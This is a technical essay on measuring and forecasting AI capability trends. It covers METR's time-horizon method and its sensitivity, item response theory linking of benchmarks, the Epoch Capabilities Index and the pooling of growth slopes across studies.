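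The slope between MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores for the same six systems is close to 1 or close to 2, depending on the unit. It is higher in logarithms than in raw scores because a point is a larger percentage gain on the test with lower scores. In logits, the slope is close to 1, so a constant shift describes the data well. This good fit does not make logits the correct unit, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning, and a slope of 1 cannot show that the two tests measure the same ability.

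Both samples are also very small. The 95% interval for the MMLU slope in logits runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the new test could compress gains by up to about a fifth or stretch them by up to 16%. Costa would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a slope of 1 only if the difference were about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared systems for METR's test and 23 for MMLU, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Evaluators could use fewer systems if they chose ones that span the whole range of old scores.

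### How METR calculates a time horizon

Much of the appeal of METR's time horizon is that hours of human work are easier to interpret than logits. It combines measurements of how long people take to complete tasks with the logistic curve described earlier, which METR fits to each AI model's results.

To time its tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task, but METR lacked valid timings for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about the background to each task than people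 who do similar work every day.

Each AI model then attempts each task several times. In a research note from March 2026, METR gives the formula for the probability p that a model succeeds at a task that takes people time t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

METR finds the h and β that best match each model's results, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. At p = 80%, the left side is ln 4, which gives:

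80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The parameter β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly this ratio, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

By this formula, a time horizon is a logit scale expressed in units of human time. If β is 0.6 and a model's success rate on tasks of one length rises from 50% to 60%, as in the earlier example, its horizon doubles. A rise from 90% to 95% makes the horizon about 3.5 times as long.

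The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take a person. The AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of about that length, and the AI's chance of success varies from task to task. For example, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

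### How much the horizon depends on METR's choices

A single curve is fitted to tasks that take from a second to more than 20 hours, so failures on very easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The change only improved the model's results, but it made the best-fitting curve steeper, so the curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

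A modelling mistake had a similar effect until March 2026, when METR removed a penalty that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the penalty had also made the trend slightly too steep. Other reasonable curves that METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

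The choice of tasks matters more. METR's confidence intervals account for this choice and often extend a factor of two in each direction. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models changed by only 5–10%. Almost all of that drop came from removing the model's high scores on a handful of tasks about optimizing machine learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate.

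### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Human time does predict success well overall, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in 2025. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the relationship is even, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In place of a straight line they used a flexible curve f, the same for every AI model:

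ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability. They also fitted a fuller version that lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

The estimated curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Within that range, tasks that take people much longer than others are only slightly harder for AI, so a small gain in ability can extend a model's horizon across most of the range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

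The flat stretch covers almost four doublings, or more than two years of apparent progress at one doubling every seven months. Much of that progress may reflect the scale more than the models. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better than the baseline, a version of METR's logistic with the same steepness for every AI model. Their result weakens the idea that each doubling on the chart represents an equal advance, though they do not dispute the chart's exponential growth.

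The newest models have horizons far above 30 minutes, so the flat stretch mainly affects the early part of the trend. A forecaster can check its influence by fitting the trend only to models with horizons above 30 minutes. A similar stretch could exist among tasks that take many hours or days, but METR's suite has had few tasks that long, so it would be hard to detect.

### Errors in the human times

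METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates it uses when it has no timing are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

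METR averages only successful attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, includes the uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no one completed in its estimate of the trend.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | Changed by less than 10% in every variation |
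| Confidence intervals for horizons | 14% wider after including uncertainty in human times |
| Horizons after counting failed human attempts | 28–47% longer |
| Horizons after a systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor does not change the line's slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, moves the date when the line reaches a given task length by a little over four months.

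An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors worked on the harder tasks, which could cause such an error. Long tasks would then have shorter measured times than if the contractors who did the easy tasks had done them. For example, if measured time were proportional to true time raised to the power 0.9, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of about 3.2 months. If METR instead overestimates long tasks by more than short ones, the true doubling time would be longer than the measured one.

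### The versions and the latest trend

Most tasks in METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). As models improved, METR needed longer tasks to tell them apart. Version 1.1, which replaced the original in early 2026, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with version 1.1 too.

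Estimates of the doubling time have shortened over time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) compared the long-run rate with the rates in 2024 and early 2025. After the release of version 1.1, *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) estimated growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
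| METR, version 1.0 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| *METR time horizons now 10x year*, version 1.1 | From 2024 | 3.6 months | 10× |
| METR's November 2026 update | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10× |

These estimates overlap in models and tasks, so they do not independently confirm one another. The change of version may also explain part of the faster growth, as Costa's slope of 1.206 suggests, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because ryan_greenblatt found a shorter doubling time for 2025 before version 1.1 existed. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and the November figure shows no slowdown so far.

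METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks to the original suite, which let METR measure models beyond the old limit. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, gives the doubling time as 3.6 months and names GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish tasks of about a working week.

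The combined trend depends on whether human times are comparable across the two sets. The times for the added tasks are estimates, and an error in them would affect the newest models most. Suppose these estimates were 50% too high, and a forecaster compared a new model that depends on them with one released a year earlier that does not. The new model's horizon would be too long by 0.58 doublings, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months over that year would correspond to a true one of about 4.4 months, which is still fast.

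The update also includes more open-ended tasks that test judgment, and these are harder to express in hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These grades rank the models but do not measure the gaps between them, so a forecaster cannot use them to calculate a doubling time.

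The 3.6-month doubling therefore describes tasks with answers that a program can check, mostly in software. It could still apply to other work if horizons there were shorter by a constant factor, and earlier METR research found similar exponential trends at different levels in several domains. But Naam found that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. That comparison is weak evidence about the long-run rate, because it covers four months at one company and relies on converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into horizons. It is still a reason for forecasters not to assume that everyday work has the same doubling time as checkable tasks.

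## Linking tests through models that took both

Converting scores to logits does not make two tests equally hard. Schools face the same problem when one class averages 70% on an easy exam and another averages 50% on a hard one, because no one can tell from the averages which class is stronger. But if some students took both exams, a statistician can use their results to estimate how much harder the second exam is, and then compare everyone. Testing specialists call this linking, and call the shared students or questions anchors.

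The usual tool is item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In a common version, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out, the probability P that a person answers a question correctly is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker people from stronger ones. The logit of P is a(θ − b). Suppose a is 1 for every question, the questions within each exam are equally difficult, and a student gets 73% on an easy exam and 27% on a hard one. The logits are 1 and −1, so the second exam is two units harder. Subtracting the logits cancels the student's ability, so a weaker or stronger student would give the same difference, apart from chance. For this reason, *Evaluating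 General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends IRT for comparing AI systems that took different tests, which a simple count of correct answers does not allow.

A model that took both tests is much less useful for linking them if it got nearly every question right on one, because its score then provides little information about how hard that test is. If P is the model's chance of answering a question correctly and a is the question's discrimination, the answer provides a²P(1 − P) of information about the model's ability, and the same amount about the question's difficulty. This is 0.25a² when P is 50% but only 0.02a² when P is 98%.

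### From exam questions to benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied this idea to published benchmark results. They treated each benchmark as if it were a single question with partial credit:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is high and scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. The equation does not include release dates or compute, so it does not assume that capability rises with either.

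The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), using consistent settings. Other scores came from outside sources that often used different agent software for different models. Where a model had results from several settings, the team took the highest, which can introduce bias. It left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to link the tests.

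A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize:

Σ(actual score − predicted score)² + penalty

The penalty, a form of regularization, grows with the square of the estimates. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every test it took would have an infinite capability estimate, because the logit of 100% is infinite. But the penalty also shrinks estimates that are extreme for good reason.

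The fit involves 253 free numbers, so there are only about five scores for each.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

The scores alone cannot determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Halving all capabilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes doesn't change the predictions either. Without a rule for choosing among these equivalent solutions, a forecaster could not compare this year's fit with last year's.

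Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's zero point and unit by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a test of common-sense language understanding called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort is at 2.65. These are distances from WinoGrande's difficulty, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. Using a different reference benchmark made little difference to the estimates.

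### Why one shared model is not enough

Suppose Model A scores 50% and Model B 88% on test 1, while Model B scores 50% and Model C 88% on test 2. Model B is the only anchor. We set test 1's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The logit of 50% is 0 and the logit of 88% is about 2, so Model A's ability is 0 and Model B's is 2. Because Model B scores 50% on test 2, that test's difficulty must also be 2.

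Model C's ability depends on the slope of test 2, which is unknown:

Model C's ability = 2 + 2/α

If the slope is 1, Model C is at 4, and the gain from B to C equals the gain from A to B. If the slope is 2, Model C is at 3, and the gain from B to C is half the gain from A to B. Both cases fit the four scores perfectly. After fixing the zero and the unit, the analyst still has five unknowns (three abilities, one difficulty and one slope) and only four scores.

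A second anchor would settle this if its ability were far enough from Model B's. The table gives the scores two candidates would get on test 2.

| Slope of test 2 | Model C's ability | Score of Model A (ability 0) | Score of a model with ability 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 27% | 49% |
| 1 | 4 | 12% | 48% |
| 2 | 3 | 2% | 45% |

Testing Model A would clearly distinguish the three cases. The other candidate's scores would differ by only a few points between cases, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance or a change of prompt.

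With two anchors, the slope of test 2 is the difference between their logits on that test divided by the difference between their abilities. Costa estimated the same kind of ratio when comparing MMLU with MMLU-Pro in logits. If each logit on test 2 has an independent error with standard deviation s, and the abilities are known, the standard error of the slope is:

s√2/(ability gap)

For s = 0.3, the error in the slope is about 0.2 when the anchors are two units apart and over 4 when they are 0.1 units apart. More anchors reduce the error, but only if they are spread out. Their scores also need to be far from 0% and 100%, because a model that fails every question on test 2 would do so at almost any slope.

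Real benchmarks often lack such anchors. An early version of Epoch AI's data included scores on GSM8K (school-level mathematics), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and the much harder FrontierMath. No model had scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Dozens had scores on both FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, but only five had scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and GSM8K. All five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and 7% or less on OTIS Mock AIME, so these results alone would give a poor estimate of the difference in difficulty between the two tests. The full index includes many other benchmarks that can help link them.

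*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) simulated leaderboards for 15 models and six scaffolds, the agent software that lets a model use tools. Increasing the share of model–scaffold pairs with results from 30% to 60% improved the estimates, while increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 500 helped little. A forecaster who wants to link two benchmarks may therefore make better use of money by running a few older and newer models on both than by lengthening either test.

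An anchor model that is unusually good at one of the tests can also distort the link. If developers had trained Model B heavily on tasks like those in test 2, it might score 62% instead of 50%. Test 2 would then appear half a unit easier than it is for other models, and the estimate of Model C's ability would be half a unit too low. Errors like this accumulate when a long chain of tests connects old models to new ones. If ten links each had an independent error of 0.2 units, the total error would be about 0.6 units, or 2 units if all the errors went in the same direction.

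*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) checks a safety benchmark for differential item functioning. For each question, the analyst compares models of similar overall ability from two groups to see whether one group is more likely to pass. A forecaster could do the same with whole benchmarks, using developers or model generations as the groups, and avoid linking through tests that favor one group.

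### How well the equation fits

Ho and colleagues measured fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the equation accounts for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Across the whole dataset, it was 0.86, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. An index with that much error is accurate enough to track progress over several years, but not to rank models that are close together.

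Some of the equation's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The team saw this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were optimizing for different skills.

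The team also checked whether developers' choice of benchmarks to report inflated its capability estimates. It compared nine benchmarks that a leading developer had reported with ten that none had, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The difference was not statistically significant, but a comparison of so few benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect.

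Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high, because few models have done well on the tests and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Scores close to zero barely help to determine the slope, and the difficulty estimate depends on the slope. For example, if the best model scores 2%, the test's difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's capability at a slope of 1, but only about two units above it at a slope of 2. Models reach 50% on a benchmark when their capability equals its difficulty, so overestimating the difficulty makes the forecast date too late.

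Another weakness is that the fit uses the average score on each benchmark, so MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, counts as one result per model, the same as a much smaller test. If its makers split it into two halves of similar difficulty and published a score for each, MMLU would have roughly twice the weight in the fit, which could change the index even though no model had answered any new questions.

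Results for individual questions would solve this, but many benchmarks do not publish them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should. With such data, researchers could also check whether a benchmark measures one coherent ability or partly measures contamination or question format.

Ability in IRT is not the same as accuracy, even with complete data. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions. In the formula above, each correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. If two models each answer a different one of two questions correctly, the model that answered the more discriminating question gets the higher estimate. This is reasonable if discrimination reflects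 the ability of interest, but the rankings may surprise a reader who expects the index to work like an average score.

### How Epoch AI now calculates the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation, but Epoch AI now fits it with Bayesian statistics. The analysts specify which values are plausible before seeing the data, then use the scores to update them. This gives a range of plausible capabilities for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI publishes the mean of that range as the model's ECI, with a 90% interval around it.

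| | Ho and colleagues (2025) | Current ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Models included | Scores on at least four benchmarks | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Fitting method | Least squares with a penalty | Bayesian |
| Error in scores | Same weight for every error | Separate noise level for each benchmark, smaller near 0% and 100% |
| Zero and unit | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
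| Uncertainty | How far an estimate can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |

The new rule includes a model only if it has four scores away from the extremes, which addresses the problem of uninformative anchors. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count.

The treatment of error has also changed. For a benchmark with noise level s and a predicted score μ, the standard deviation of actual scores is:

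2s√(μ(1 − μ))

If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 at 90% and about 3 at 98%. A three-point error is therefore more surprising near the top of the scale than in the middle, but least squares gives both errors the same weight.

To show what the slopes mean, Epoch AI's explanation of the method uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4, ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine learning tasks).

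| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The same ten-point gain in ECI adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on ARC-AGI, so someone who saw only the ARC-AGI scores could easily think progress was more than twice as fast.

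To set the scale, Epoch AI first requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. It then stretches and shifts the results so that the two reference models score 130 and 150. Those scores are fixed, so they have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. An error in the estimated distance between the reference models has a larger effect on the scores of models further from them. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is 24 points above GPT-5. If the true distance between the reference models were 10% larger than estimated, that lead would shrink to about 22 points.

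Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if its own scores stay the same. A forecaster should take all the values from one download, because adding this month's new models to a table saved last year would mix two slightly different scales.

### Whether one number is enough

The equation assumes that models differ along a single dimension. If so, benchmarks should largely agree on which models are better, and they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject. But part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above GPT-2, which is weak evidence about whether the best current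 models share the same strengths.

Burnham (2025), in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for a second dimension with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats the step on the remaining variation. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a general ability would. The second was only borderline significant compared with random data. It gave positive weights to tests of long computer tasks and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

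Burnham had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the first component look stronger than it is. Earlier work on the number of dimensions is also inconsistent. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three separate factors in language models' results and another found only one.

A dominant first component has two possible explanations, which Burnham calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability raises scores on all the benchmarks. In the contingent one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for a trend line because, if the contingent explanation is right, the index would keep rising steadily only while developers kept investing in every area. Burnham considers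 the second component a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation, since it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding.

One dimension works much worse once people are included. Most people score nearly 100% on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single ordering by difficulty can fit both groups. A four-dimensional Bayesian version of the index from 2026 therefore gives each model and each of nine groups of people four abilities:

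logit(score) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d

Each θ is an ability, each a is the benchmark's weight on that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The formula also adjusts for guessing. Judging by the benchmarks that depend most on each ability, the four abilities are roughly abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and the kind of question answering found in older tests.

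This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did, which is good evidence that comparisons with people need more than one dimension. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the four abilities only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. A forecaster can use the results to see which human comparisons are plausible, but they don't establish the four abilities as facts about AI.

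Sparse data are a problem for one-dimensional IRT too. AI benchmarks have many questions and few models, whose abilities may be bunched together, while human exams usually have far more test-takers than questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The traditional methods sometimes became impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution. The ECI avoids the size problem by using one score per benchmark, but it still relies on a small and unusual set of models.

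Epoch AI partly addresses the problem of multiple skills by publishing separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all scaled to match its general index. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general index of 160. The separate index is usually better for forecasting a single field, although it uses fewer scores.

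### Whether equal steps on the index are equal gains

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the scores cannot establish this. The scores rank the models, but the size of the gaps between them comes from the choice of a logistic curve.

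The earlier example with three models shows why. With both slopes at 1, their abilities were 0, 2 and 4, which looks like steady progress. Now replace each ability and difficulty x with e^(x/2). The abilities become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second gain is 2.7 times the first. If C′ and D′ are the new values, this equation gives exactly the same scores as before:

score = 1/(1 + (D′/C′)^(2α))

The new scale fits equally well and is about as simple, so no benchmark result could favor one scale over the other. The choice still affects forecasts. If the three models came out a year apart, a straight line through the original abilities puts next year's model at 6. On the new scale, a straight line through the last two models puts it at 12.1, which is equivalent to 5 on the original scale. On a test with difficulty 5 and slope 1, the first line predicts a score of 73% and the second predicts 50%.

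Ho and colleagues found that curves with different shapes can fit the data almost equally well. Replacing the logistic with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% changed R² only from 0.864 to 0.868. The essay's author accepts that this kind of change would have little effect on the overall picture. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so most reasonable curves would produce similar charts.

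The author is more concerned about changes in the benchmarks. The equation assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. If newer tests have curves of a different shape or focus on different skills, a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. The author found that the curves for benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those for earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty in the fit. Many of the new tests also cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them could have tilted the index toward what the newest models do best.

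This evidence is far from conclusive, as the author says. The newer tests may simply be better at separating models, in which case the equation handles them correctly. Older tests may also have low estimated slopes because most models in the data score near the top of those tests. Education researchers have had a similar problem with vertical scaling, which links tests for different school years to measure how much children learn. Depending on the method, the same children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down as they get older.

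A stricter form of IRT requires all questions to have the same slope. A one-unit gain in ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, which gives the unit a clear meaning. Forecasters would have to choose benchmarks carefully to meet this condition, and the unit would still describe success on test questions, not usefulness at work.

Ho and colleagues call the single number over-simplified but defend it as a starting point. Few people had tried to link this many benchmarks, and the team wanted to see whether the simplest version would give sensible results. It ranked models much as experienced users do and tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons closely. It also takes very few resources, because it reuses existing scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds the practical argument that individual benchmarks saturate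 too quickly to show long trends.

These are good reasons to trust the index's broad ordering of models, but weaker reasons to trust the distances between them. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1.0 units from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that sparse data on early models may be partly responsible, or that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller. The essay's explanation is that the equation doesn't guarantee that its units will match people's sense of progress.

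## Averaging slopes and exponents from separate studies

Linking two tests requires models that took both, and many studies have no models in common. A forecaster can still estimate a slope within each study and average the slopes. A constant difference in difficulty between the tests does not affect the slopes, so the forecaster does not need to estimate it. But the slopes need a common unit, because a test that stretches gains also makes the slope steeper. The newer version of METR's suite stretched gains in Costa's comparison.

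The formulas come from meta-analysis, the set of statistical methods for combining studies. Medical researchers apply them to slopes in dose-response meta-analysis, where each study estimates how much a risk changes per unit of exposure, such as one drink per day.

### Fixed-effect and random-effects averages

Suppose k studies report slopes bᵢ with standard errors sᵢ. A fixed-effect average assumes that all the studies estimate one true slope and differ only by sampling error. It weights each study by its precision:

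wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

mean = Σwᵢbᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard error 1/√(Σwᵢ)

The statistic Q tests the assumption by adding up the weighted squared distances from the mean:

Q = Σwᵢ(bᵢ − mean)²

If the true slopes were equal, Q would be about k − 1 on average. A much larger value is evidence of heterogeneity, meaning real differences between the slopes. Two further statistics describe it:

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q

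τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

I² is the share of the observed variation that sampling error does not explain. τ² is the variance of the true slopes, estimated here by the DerSimonian–Laird method. Analysts set either estimate to zero if it is negative.

A random-effects average assumes that the true slopes vary around a mean. It uses the weights 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), which become nearly equal when τ² is large. The 95% prediction interval for the true slope in a new study is:

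mean ± t·√(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the random-effects mean, and t comes from the t distribution, usually with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

Take three studies whose slopes are in orders of magnitude per year, so that a slope of 1 means tenfold annual growth.

| Study | Slope | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 44% | 35% |
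| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 44% | 35% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Fixed-effect mean | 0.54 (standard error 0.03) |
| Q | 22.2, where equal slopes would give about 2 |
| I² | 91% |
| τ | 0.19 |
| Random-effects mean | 0.62 (standard error 0.12) |
| 95% prediction interval | −0.36 to 1.60 |

I² depends on the standard errors as well as on how far apart the slopes are, so it is easy to misread as a measure of the slopes' spread alone. If all three standard errors were three times as large, I² would fall to 19% with the same slopes. For forecasting, τ is more useful because it is in the same unit as the slopes.

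### Forecasting a fourth case

The fixed-effect mean implies growth of about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 4.1. That range is much too narrow for forecasting a new case, since two of the three studies have slopes outside it. The prediction interval runs from a fall of more than half each year to 40-fold annual growth, so these studies provide almost no information about how fast a fourth case will grow.

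Most of that width comes from having only three studies. They barely determine τ, whose 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.6. Some textbooks use k − 2 degrees of freedom instead, which would widen the prediction interval to between −2.3 and 3.5. More precise measurements would not help, because even if the three slopes had no error, the interval would be −0.62 to 1.88. Ten studies with the same τ and similar standard errors would narrow it to about 0.15 to 1.08.

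Study C's own slope is much better information for forecasting the case in study C than the mean slope is. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) describes the options as complete pooling (one value for every group), no pooling (a separate value for each) and partial pooling (separate values drawn from a shared distribution). Partial pooling moves each slope toward the mean by an amount that depends on the slope's error. Study C's estimate would go from 0.90 to 0.84, and study A's from 0.40 to 0.41.

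### Explaining why the slopes differ

Meta-regression tries to explain the spread with a trait z of each study, such as the year its data begin:

bᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁zᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here uᵢ is the remaining heterogeneity and eᵢ is sampling error. If z explains much of the spread, the forecaster can predict a new case from its value of z, with a narrower interval. Three studies are far too few for this, because almost any trait that increases from A to C will appear to explain the slopes. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten studies per trait. Even then, the studies may differ in other ways that are correlated with z.

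Many papers report several slopes, for example one for each benchmark or subset of models. Suppose study A split its result into five such slopes, all 0.40 with a standard error of 0.05, using heavily overlapping data. Counting them as five studies would pull the fixed-effect mean from 0.54 down to 0.45 and cut its standard error from 0.033 to 0.020. A multilevel model avoids this by separating differences between studies (uᵢ) from differences within them (vᵢⱼ):

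bᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The analyst also has to allow for correlation between the errors eᵢⱼ, since slopes estimated from the same models share some of their noise. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out a similar problem with public leaderboards in *AI Cartography*. Many entries are modified copies of a few base models, so treating them as independent exaggerates precision.

Dose-response studies usually report each dose relative to one reference group, so an error in that group affects every result. Suppose an analyst has three equally spaced and equally noisy measurements, expresses the later two relative to the first, and forces the line through that first point. Treating the two differences as independent makes the slope's standard error about 15% too small. An AI trend chart has the same flaw if it expresses every model's result as a multiple of GPT-4's and forces the line through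 GPT-4. An analyst can correct this by including the shared error when calculating the weights, or by going back to the original measurements and fitting an ordinary line.

Publication bias can also make an average wrong. If researchers publish noisy results mainly when the slope is steep, less precise studies will tend to have steeper slopes. One correction fits a line through the slopes plotted against their standard errors and takes the line's value at a standard error of zero. In the example, that gives 0.10, far below every observed slope, because the whole correction depends on study C. A selection model instead estimates how likely a result is to be published given its statistical significance. Both methods need many more studies than the example has.

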